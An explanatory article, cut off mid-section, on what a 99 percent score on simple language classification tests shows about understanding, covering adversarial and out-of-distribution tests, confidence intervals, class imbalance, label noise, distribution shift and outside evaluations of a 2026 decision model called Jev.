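# What a 99 Percent Score on Simple Language Tests Shows About Understanding, and What Adversarial Tests Add

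## Simple classification tests and the claim of understanding

In a classification test, a computer system reads a piece of text and picks one label from a fixed list. The list may have only two labels, such as *positive* and *negative* for the opinion in a film review, or dozens, such as the possible reasons for a message to a bank. Because each item has one answer counted as correct, a program can quickly mark thousands of answers and calculate a single percentage score. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have long used these scores to compare systems and judge the field's progress.

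Scores in the high nineties are now common on the easier tests. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, correctly labelled 96.4 percent of a well-known set of film-review sentences in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a decision model, which returns a choice, a score or a probability rather than text. Whether such a score, or even one of 99 percent, shows that a system understands what it reads depends on how the test was built and on what "understands" means.

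### From input to scored answer

The film-review sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In the version that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included in *GLUE*, their collection of nine English tests, each sentence has a positive or negative label based on human judgements. Suppose the annotators marked the sentence "The first hour drags, but the ending is worth the wait" as positive. The system receives the sentence and the two options, without the annotators' label, and computes a probability for each option, say 0.91 for positive and 0.09 for negative. A scoring program compares the more probable option with the annotators' label and records 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. A probability of 0.51 for positive would have earned the same point. Accuracy does not measure calibration, which is how closely the confidence a system reports matches how often it is right.

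Jev returns its probabilities directly. For two models that normally write text, Deußer and colleagues gave each option a short code, such as a letter, and looked at the probability the model assigned to each code as the next token (the unit in which such models read and write). They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, which gave them a probability for every option without having the model generate text.

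In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to label a pair of sentences *entailment* if the second, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise, *contradiction* if it contradicts the premise, and *neutral* if it does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a large early collection of such pairs. In one pair, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". When Deußer and colleagues gave Jev NLI items, they put the two sentences in separate fields named premise and hypothesis and added a one-sentence description to each label. Scoring then worked exactly as it did for the film review.

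For SNLI, paid workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, including every test item, four other people then labelled the pair afresh, and the label that at least three of the five people chose became the "gold" label. All five agreed on the soccer pair, but annotators were unanimous on only 58.3 percent of the pairs checked this way, and an individual's label matched the gold label 89.0 percent of the time. The test score measures how often a system matches the gold label, so a system at 99 percent would agree with the majority more often than the annotators themselves did.

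Some labels also depend on a convention about whether both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if they do. If the sentences may describe different boats, the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues tied the sentences in each pair to one photographed scene, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### The standard procedure

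*Adversarial testing* (Potts, 2020), a set of Stanford lecture slides, sets out the usual procedure in five steps. Researchers create a dataset from a single process. They divide it into a training set and a test set that share no items, and put the test set aside. They develop the system on the training set. They measure the system's accuracy on the test set only after all development is over, and report the result as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalize.

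For a test of *n* items, where x_i is the text of an item, y_i its correct label and f(x_i) the label that the system picks, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}$$

The term after the summation sign equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ. A system that gets 990 of 1,000 items right has an accuracy of 0.99, or 99 percent.

Test scores are informative mainly because the test set is kept separate from the training set. Bowman and colleagues used 550,152 sentence pairs for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for the final test, and made sure that no photo caption appeared in more than one part. One of their classifiers, which used the overlap between the two sentences and long lists of words and word pairs, scored 99.7 percent on the training pairs and 78.2 percent on the test pairs. So a system can score 99 percent on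 material it has already seen and much lower on new material of the same kind.

A held-out score estimates how the system would do on an endless supply of further items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test data are independent of the system, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The first condition is hard to meet today because large models train on huge collections of text that may include the test items, a problem called contamination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a contamination rate above 50 percent for QNLI, one of the nine GLUE tests, in popular training collections.

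Current practice also departs from the five steps in that evaluators often do not train the system on the test's own training set. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev no worked examples (a zero-shot set-up). They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 items from outside the evaluation data, and did not change it after that, which kept them from tuning the question to the test. But TypeSafe AI has not published Jev's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the test resembles that data or whether the data include the test itself.

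### Ordinary, out-of-distribution and adversarial tests

An ordinary, or non-adversarial, test consists of items that people collected without trying to make a system fail. Its items are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the data researchers used to develop the system, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Du, He and colleagues (2022) write the in-distribution case as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y) in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, where X is the text and Y is the label. In the out-of-distribution case, the two sides differ. An adversarial test consists of items that people or programs wrote, selected or edited to make a system fail.

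The table gives an example of each kind of test, all based on one starting sentence. The ordinary and adversarial premises are from Potts's slides. The out-of-distribution premise is invented, written in the style of a telephone transcript for a system trained only on captions.

| Test | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in-distribution | A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow. | A child is sitting on a sled in the snow. | entailment |
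| Out-of-distribution | so yeah she's, uh, pulling the kid along, he's sitting on the sled, snow everywhere | A child is sitting on a sled in the snow. | entailment |
| Adversarial | A child is pulling a woman on a sled in the snow. | A child is sitting on a sled in the snow. | neutral |

Only testing can show how different a new source must be from the training data before a model's score drops. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a dataset designed to allow such tests. It covers ten genres of American English, from government reports to telephone calls, but only five appear in the training set. ESIM, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 72.3 percent on the genres it had trained on and 72.1 percent on the others. The same MultiNLI-trained model scored 60.7 percent on SNLI's photo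 captions, while a version trained on captions scored 86.7 percent. Both the new genres and the captions were out-of-distribution, but the score dropped substantially only on the captions.

The adversarial premise in the table uses the same words as the original in a different order. A system that answers "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis share enough words gets the ordinary item right and this one wrong. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answer on most test items but is not a valid way to do the task. Challenge sets are test sets in which a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

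Many shortcuts exploit annotation artifacts, which are patterns that give away the answer because of how a dataset was written or labelled. Du and colleagues, reviewing models of the BERT generation, which began in 2018, report that NLI models tended to answer "contradiction" when an item contained a word such as "never" or "no". Researchers look for artifacts with a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each item. Wang and colleagues trained two such models on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI, without the premises, and tested them on NLI pairs that experts had written for GLUE. The models scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent, close to chance for three labels, so the artifacts they had learned did not help on those pairs.

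Swapping the woman and the child changes the correct answer, and a system passes by changing its answer too. Other adversarial edits, such as replacing "woman" with "lady", are label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same and the system has to keep giving it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, require that a human would still accept the stated answer for the altered item, and that the altered item stays close to the original. This is easy with images, since a little noise does not turn a cat into a dog. Most edits to a sentence do change its meaning, so somebody has to check that the original answer is still correct.

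Tests that edit existing items produce several rates that are easy to confuse. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered items that the system answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that an edit turns wrong; *JevAdvBench* (2026), for example, counts an attack only if the clean answer was right and the edit left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy under attack is the share of all items that the system still answers correctly after the attack. If a system first gets 990 of 1,000 items right and an adversary overturns 330 of those answers, the attack success rate is 330 out of 990, or 33.3 percent, and accuracy under attack is 660 out of 1,000, or 66 percent. A system with high clean accuracy can still have low accuracy under attack. In *JevBreak* (2026), a version of Jev falls from 99.2 percent clean accuracy to 39.6 percent under attack.

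Adversarial testing entered language research around 2017, when scores on ordinary tests were coming close to human ones. On SNLI, the best models were within a few points of human accuracy. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the leading system had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 84.7, against 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang doubted that such systems truly understood language, and roughly halved the average score of sixteen of them by adding a distracting sentence to the paragraphs. In the same year, *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reported on a shared task called Build It Break It, which tested systems beyond the distributions of their training data. Hector Levesque had already asked in 2013 for questions that "cheap tricks" could not answer. He turned to a type of sentence that Terry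 Winograd used in 1972, where one word decides what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too small," "it" means the suitcase, but if "small" is changed to "large," "it" means the trophy. Scores on ordinary tests kept rising after 2017. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that GLUE scores went from between 60 and 70 at the test's release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year.

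### Three claims about understanding

The claim that a system with a 99 percent score understands language can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest of the three claims is that the system labels inputs of this kind correctly. It is the only one that accuracy measures directly. Even this claim requires a small inference from the test items to further items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference, and it is justified when their three conditions hold.

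A stronger claim is that the system finds its labels by using the meaning of the text. Accuracy measures how many answers are correct, not how the system reached them. One of the models that Williams and colleagues tested represents a sentence as the sum of the numerical codes of its words. Because a sum does not depend on order, "a woman is pulling a child" and "a child is pulling a woman" are the same input to this model. Whatever its training, it cannot give different answers to the ordinary and the adversarial item in the table. It still scored 80.6 percent on SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 34.3 percent. The individual words do carry much of the meaning, but who did what to whom is also part of it, and most of the test did not depend on that part.

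The remaining claim is that the system will also label inputs unlike these correctly, and will do so by using their meaning. Wang and colleagues had this in mind when they described human understanding as "general, flexible, and robust". Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from a score on one test to performance on others an extrapolation inference, which needs evidence from those other tests. They distinguish it from a conceptualization inference, which goes from a set of tests to the task itself and needs an argument that the tests capture what the task involves. That argument is hard to make for "language". Even if a system classified the opinions in film reviews, product reviews and letters to the editor without a mistake, we would not know whether it could understand a lease.

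The claims about meaning and about unfamiliar inputs are connected, because a system that uses meaning should keep its answer when only the wording changes and change it when the meaning changes. This is why many researchers, according to Hupkes and colleagues, take a failure to generalize as proof that the model never learned the task in the intended way. Potts says more cautiously that the fault may lie in the model or in the dataset used to develop it. Success is also hard to interpret, because an adversarial item rules out only the shortcuts that get it wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that scores of any kind are the wrong evidence and proposes examining the computations inside the model instead.

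## What 99 percent means as a statistic

The most modest of the three claims is that a system labels inputs of this kind correctly. How strongly a 99 percent score supports this claim depends on the number of test items, the mix of labels, the errors in the reference labels and how people will use the system. Assessing these factors is mostly arithmetic and doesn't require a view on what understanding is.

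### Sampling error

A different set of 1,000 film reviews from the same source would have produced a slightly different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. A system that labels 990 of 1,000 reviews correctly has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 99 percent, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for its generalized accuracy.

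The textbook formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed share of correct answers p̂, the number of items *n* and a constant *z* (1.96 for a 95 percent interval), and goes up and down from p̂ by

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 99 correct answers out of 100, the Wald margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 / 100), or about 0.0195, so the interval runs from 97.0 to 101.0 percent, which includes impossible accuracies above 100 percent. With a perfect score, the term under the root becomes zero, so the interval wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in machine-written text, gives the example of a rate of 180 out of 180, for which the Wald interval runs from 100 to 100 percent.

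Statisticians have known for a long time that this formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its failures are more widespread than textbooks suggest, and for small samples they recommended either the Wilson interval or one named after Harold Jeffreys. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{n\hat{p}+\frac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+\frac{1}{4}z^2}$$

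With *z* = 1.96, *z*² is about 3.84. For 99 out of 100, the centre of the interval is (99 + 1.92) / 103.84, or 0.972. Each end is 1.96 × √(0.99 + 0.96) / 103.84, or 0.026, from the centre, so the interval runs from 94.6 to 99.8 percent. In effect, the formula adds about four imaginary items to the test, half of them right and half wrong, which pulls the centre slightly towards 50 percent. For 180 out of 180, the interval runs from 97.9 to 100 percent.

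| Correct answers | 95 percent interval for accuracy | Same interval as an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 94.6 to 99.8 percent | 0.2 to 5.4 percent |
| 990 of 1,000 | 98.2 to 99.5 percent | 0.5 to 1.8 percent |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 98.8 to 99.2 percent | 0.8 to 1.2 percent |

The error-rate column is more informative. A system that makes one mistake on a 100-item test may be wrong once in 18 inputs or less than once in 500, and that difference matters to a user.

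Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that if researchers drew many test sets and computed a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. This does not mean that a particular interval contains the true accuracy with 95 percent probability. Bowyer and colleagues also checked the Wald formula against simulated tests with known answers. With 100 questions per test, its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Anglin (2026) found in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that this share sometimes dropped to 60 percent or below for high scores on fewer than 50 items.

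Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they are not. Messages by the same writer reflect the same habits, so a system that misreads one is more likely to misread the others. Anglin corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of texts per writer and ρ measures how alike the system's results are within one writer's texts. Suppose 100 people wrote ten messages each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the interval for a score of 99 percent widens from 98.2–99.5 to 97.7–99.6. SNLI has some of this structure too, since each worker wrote three sentences for the same caption.

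Comparisons between systems are less reliable than single scores. If one system gets 990 of 1,000 items right and another gets 985, their intervals (98.2 to 99.5 and 97.5 to 99.1) overlap. Overlap alone does not settle whether one system is better. Because both systems answered the same items, it is better to compare them item by item, as Bowyer and colleagues describe for paired samples. Only the items that one system got right and the other got wrong then count. If the two systems have no mistakes in common, there are 25 such items, and they split 15 to 10. Twenty-five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 42 percent of the time. If the better system's ten mistakes are all among the other's fifteen, there are only five such items, all in favour of the better system, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 6 percent of the time. Neither result is strong evidence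 that one system is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated at the model level when the top scores are this close, because it may no longer distinguish between the best systems.

### Class balance

Sampling error shrinks as a test grows, but a large test can mislead for other reasons. Suppose 1 percent of the messages on a website are harmful, and a test uses 10,000 of them, 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless. A program that answers "harmless" every time, without reading the messages, scores 99 percent.

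Two other measures expose it. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. The table compares the program with two invented filters that have the same accuracy.

| System | Harmful messages flagged, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,900 | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless" | 0 | 0 | 99 percent | 0 percent | undefined |
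| Lenient filter | 80 | 80 | 99 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Strict filter | 99 | 99 | 99 percent | 99 percent | 50 percent |

The two filters have equal precision because, when one message in a hundred is harmful, any filter that scores exactly 99 percent and flags anything must flag as many harmless messages as harmful ones. Its 100 mistakes equal the number of harmful messages, so each harmful message it catches must be offset by a harmless one it flags.

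Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common harmful messages are. If π is the base rate, r the recall and s the specificity (the share of harmless messages that the filter leaves alone), then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

The strict filter has a recall and a specificity of 99 percent. On a quieter website where only one message in 1,000 is harmful, its accuracy is still 99 percent, but its precision drops to 9 percent even though the filter hasn't changed. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags nearly all of the roughly ten harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so about ten in eleven flagged messages are harmless.

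Recall has its own sampling error, which depends on the number of harmful messages in the test, not the total number of messages. A test of 1,000 messages at the 1 percent base rate contains ten harmful ones. If a filter flags all ten, the Wilson interval for its recall still runs from 72 to 100 percent. Anglin calculates that a researcher who expects a recall of 90 percent, and wants a 90 percent confidence interval that extends no more than five points on either side, needs 99 positive cases. Finding that many requires labelling 396 texts if a quarter of them are positive, or 9,900 if 1 percent are.

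This problem mostly disappears when a test's labels are balanced. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a system can't reach 99 percent on it by ignoring its input, though it may still ignore one of the two sentences in each pair.

### Wrong reference labels

Accuracy measures agreement with the reference labels, and some of those are wrong. Take a test with two labels where a share *e* of the reference labels is wrong, and suppose that these errors have nothing to do with the system's own mistakes. A system whose true accuracy is *a* matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

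$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

With 2 percent of the labels wrong, a flawless system scores 98 percent. A system with a true accuracy of 99.5 percent scores 97.52, and one with 99 percent scores 97.04. The second system makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but its measured error rate is only about a fifth higher (2.96 percent against 2.48). The scores differ by about five items in 1,000, which is hard to tell from chance, as the comparison of 990 and 985 shows.

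In this example, the system was right and the label wrong in 1.98 of the 2.96 mismatches per hundred items. Real tests show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that label noise (wrong or ambiguous reference answers) accounted for more than half of model failures on most of the benchmarks it examined. It also found real failures hidden in the noise, on kinds of questions that leading models consistently got wrong. The paper proposes "platinum" benchmarks, which people have checked carefully enough for a score of 100 percent to be attainable.

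A score can also be too high. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a system scores 990. It disagrees with only ten labels, so it must have repeated at least ten of the wrong ones. A system that answered every item correctly would have scored 980. A system can learn the annotators' errors by training on other data they labelled or on the test itself. On such a test, a rise from 98 to 99 percent may mean that the system is giving more wrong answers.

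The share of wrong labels varies widely between tests and tends to be higher for difficult questions, because fewer people can check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. A cleaned version followed, and a September 2026 update on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page presents it as an option for researchers once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The share of wrong labels in a set of film reviews should be far lower, but even 1 percent would equal the entire error rate of a model that scores 99 percent.

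### Repeated use

People rarely use a classifier once. If each answer is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that 100 answers are all right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.366$$

or about 37 percent. From the 69th answer on, at least one mistake is more likely than none. A company that sorts 100 messages a day should expect about one mistake a day, which may be perfectly acceptable if a misdirected message costs a few minutes. If a single mistake spoils the whole job, it is not. To get through 100 answers without a mistake 99 percent of the time, the system would need an accuracy of about 99.99 percent on each.

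The calculation assumes 100 different inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test. A score from asking each question once cannot show what will happen when the same question is repeated, because different patterns of error can produce the same 99 percent. If the system has a 1 percent chance of error on every question each time, and each question is asked four times, about 96 percent of the questions will get four right answers (0.99⁴ = 0.961) and practically all will get at least one. If the system instead always answers 99 percent of the questions correctly and always fails on the remaining 1 percent, then 99 percent of the questions will get four right answers and the others will get none.

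Google DeepMind built a test around this distinction and released it on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary prompts, some text and some with images, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The researchers measured how often a model's single answers were right, whether it succeeded on a family at least once in four attempts (family pass@4), and whether it succeeded consistently across repeated runs and related prompts (family pass^4). The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right and reached 100 percent on the at-least-once measure, but averaged 85.8 percent on the consistency measure, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. The model that scored 92.4 percent was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.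 Across all 18 models, the gap between the at-least-once and consistency measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures do not carry over directly to simple language tests. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. One published prompt, for example, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test also screened its prompts. A starting prompt qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This condition was fairly easy to meet. If all five models were 99 percent reliable on a prompt, it would still qualify 18 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18. But the rule excluded every prompt that the models got right 20 times out of 20, so the results probably understate how consistent models are on easy questions in general. The results also change as models improve. Google's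 *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months and invites the public to send in everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### A change of source

Everything so far assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the test. When they do not, there is a general limit on how much accuracy can drop. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits it to work by Ben-David and colleagues from 2010 and gives it in this form, where ε is the system's error rate and P and Q are the old and new distributions of labelled inputs:

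$$\varepsilon_Q \le \varepsilon_P + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (Some authors use twice this number.) The bound holds because "the system gets this input wrong" is an event, so its probability cannot differ between the two sources by more than the largest difference for any event.

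Suppose a bank's test messages are 99 percent typed and 1 percent transcripts of phone calls. The bank then opens a telephone line, which changes the mix to 74 percent typed and 26 percent transcripts, while the messages within each group stay the same. The share of transcripts has risen by 25 points, and no other event changes by more, so the distance is 0.25. A system that is 99 percent accurate on the old mix could therefore be as low as 74 percent accurate on the new one.

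Whether accuracy falls when the mix changes depends on where the mistakes are. A system that gets every typed message right and every transcript wrong scores 99 percent on the old mix and 74 percent on the new one. If the mistakes are spread evenly over both groups, accuracy stays at 99 percent, and if they are all on typed messages, it rises to about 99.3. The old score is 99 percent in all three cases, and real systems with equal scores can differ in this way too. Scoring each group separately would have revealed the problem, but 1,000 test messages would include only about ten transcripts, and only somebody who already suspected the transcripts would look at them separately.

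For real text the limit is usually too loose to be very useful. An ideal judge, shown one text that is equally likely to come from either source, would identify the source with probability (1 + d_TV)/2, where d_TV is the total variation distance. That probability is 62.5 percent for the bank, but close to 100 percent for photo captions and telephone conversations, so the distance there is close to 1 and the formula allows accuracy to fall to zero. Actual drops can be far smaller. The unfamiliar genres in MultiNLI were presumably easy to tell from the familiar ones, yet ESIM did almost as well on them. One reason the limit is so loose is that it covers every possible classifier, including one that makes its mistakes exactly on the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues therefore derived a version with a narrower distance, which compares the sources only on sets of inputs where two classifiers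 of the type in use could disagree.

The correct labels can change as well as the texts, and the survey describes a version of the limit with a separate term for this. In SNLI, both sentences in a pair are assumed to describe the same scene. A system that had learned this convention perfectly would mislabel the pair about the sinking boats in a dataset that dropped it, even if every word was the same.

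### Average case and worst case

Accuracy is an average over inputs that arrive by chance. An adversary does not leave the choice of input to chance.

Suppose again that a system fails on 1 percent of inputs. Someone who tries 300 random inputs has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and finding the first takes 100 attempts on average. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, that person can then resend the failing input and get a failure every time. The system's accuracy on those repeated messages is zero, even though its accuracy on ordinary traffic is still 99 percent.

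The same arithmetic applies to edits of a single item. Write A(x) for the set of label-preserving edits of an input x with correct label y. Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the system gets every edit in the set right:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in A(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y_i\}$$

If every item had 300 possible edits and each edit fooled the system with an independent probability of 1 percent, the system would be right on 99 percent of edited items. But it would get all 300 edits right for only 4.9 percent of the original items. In practice, edits of the same sentence resemble each other, so the system's errors on them are not independent, and an adversary may not be able to try every edit. Accuracy under attack therefore has to be measured in experiments such as those in *JevBreak*.

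A spammer benefits from a filter's mistake only when it lets a harmful message through. The chance of that depends on recall, the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and accuracy can be a poor guide to recall. The lenient filter in the table above is 99 percent accurate but misses 20 of 100 harmful messages. A spammer who tries different messages of the kind in the test therefore needs five attempts on average, not the 100 that a 1 percent error rate might suggest. The operator can limit the number of attempts, or block a message once somebody has reported it.

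Higher average accuracy makes failures take longer to find but doesn't eliminate them. At 99.99 percent, an adversary needs about 30,000 random attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure, which is much more practical for a program than for a person. A test of 1,000 random items has less than a 10 percent chance of finding even one failure.

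## How one 2026 system scores on ordinary benchmarks

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026, and within weeks two groups of outside researchers had tested it on about 40 sets of questions. Its scores ranged from above 99 percent to little better than guessing, depending on the test.

### What Jev takes in and returns

A request to Jev consists of a *state*, which is text or structured data, and one or more questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a company that sends a customer's card transactions, account details and latest message, and asks whether the customer wants a refund. Developers can ask three types of question. A Choice picks one of up to 255 options, a Score rates the state on a scale of two to ten levels, each with a description, and a "Noul" returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no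 question is yes. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the comment "tabsfsclkj" is spam, for which Jev might return 0.98 for yes and 0.02 for no.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* advises developers to ask for "gut-check" judgments, the kind a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to split anything harder into separate questions. The company also publishes a list of Jev's weaknesses, which includes counting, comparing dates and arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* adds questions that take several steps of inference and states with a lot of irrelevant material. Tom's Hardware notes that Jev may also respond to the literal wording of a question rather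 than its meaning, which would make its scores harder to treat as evidence of understanding.

Almeida (2026), the company's founder, wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an answer outside the list in the request, but it can still pick the wrong answer from that list.

### Scores on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran version 1.13.0 of Jev on 37 public datasets, with one fixed question template for each. The 346,009 requests cost $9.15. They also sent the same requests to two open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3.8-27B, with about 28 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with about 8 billion. They removed tasks involving mathematics, code or numerical answers from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, because TypeSafe AI tells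 developers to leave arithmetic to ordinary software. Jev scored 81.4 percent on the remaining BIG-bench tasks.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on nine of the datasets.

| Test | Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Name the language of a text (20 options) | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| ARC | School science questions (3 to 5 options) | 98.8 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
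| IMDB | Opinion in a film review (2 options) | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | Opinion in a sentence from a film review (2 options) | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| WinoGrande | Puzzles like that of the trophy and the suitcase (2 options) | 91.4 | 76.3 | 61.6 |
| Banking77 | Reason for a message to a bank (77 options) | 79.7 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| ANLI | Natural language inference, adversarial items (3 options) | 73.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
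| AfriXNLI | Natural language inference in 16 African languages, English and French (3 options) | 64.0 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Emotion | Emotion in a short message (6 options) | 58.5 | 57.1 | 56.9 |

Jev scored above 99 percent on language identification and 99.3 percent on the easier part of ARC. Language identification is weak evidence of understanding, since letter combinations and a few common words are enough to tell Polish from Portuguese.

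The two film-review scores are almost equal, but the IMDB score is more precise. Deußer and colleagues calculated their intervals with the bootstrap, which involves redrawing the test items at random many times, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the score varies. The 95 percent interval runs from 96.3 to 96.7 percent for the 25,000 reviews in IMDB and from 95.1 to 97.5 percent for the 872 sentences in SST-2.

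Easy tests also hide large differences between systems. Gemma scores within about one point of Jev on film reviews and language identification, but trails it by 30 points on WinoGrande, where Gemma is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Qwen is a closer match. Jev scores higher on 27 of the 37 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. Only 11 of these differences, all in Jev's favor, are large enough that the intervals do not overlap.

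The low scores have different causes. The labels in the Emotion dataset come from hashtags, so a system can read a message correctly and still miss the hashtag the writer chose. On AfriXNLI the language matters most. Jev scored 90.5 percent in English and 82.7 in French, but between 33.8 and 70.3 in the African languages. Guessing would earn 33.3. Belebele, a reading test with four options per question and parallel questions in 122 language varieties, shows the same pattern. Jev scored 97.2 percent in English and 37.4 in Nigerian Fulfulde. A claim that Jev labels some kind of input correctly therefore has to specify the language. The exact figures may already be out of date, because TypeSafe AI said in *Jev*, its announcement of version 1.14.0, that it expected the largest improvement in multilingual support.

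The worst result was on AGB-DE, where the task was to decide whether each of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts was void under German law. Only 4.9 percent were void, so a program that called every clause valid would again have had high accuracy. Deußer and colleagues instead reported F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) and equals 1 for a perfect system. Jev's F1 was 0.204. Qwen's was 0 because it never gave a void clause a probability of 0.5 or more of being void, although its accuracy must have been about 95 percent.

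ANLI is the only test in the table for which people wrote items to fool a model. They wrote them in three rounds of increasing difficulty, and Jev's accuracy fell from 81.4 percent in the first round to 74.0 in the second and 67.7 in the third. The third-round score is 23 points lower than Jev's score on the English items of AfriXNLI, which have the same task and the same three labels. Part of that gap may arise because the two datasets' sentences come from different sources.

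### Calibration and selective prediction

TypeSafe AI trains Jev with the goal that answers with a probability of 80 percent are correct about 80 percent of the time, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* explains. To check this, Deußer and colleagues sorted Jev's answers into 15 bins by the probability of the chosen option. For each bin *b*, they compared the average probability, conf_b, with the share of correct answers, acc_b. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n_b* in each bin:

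$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

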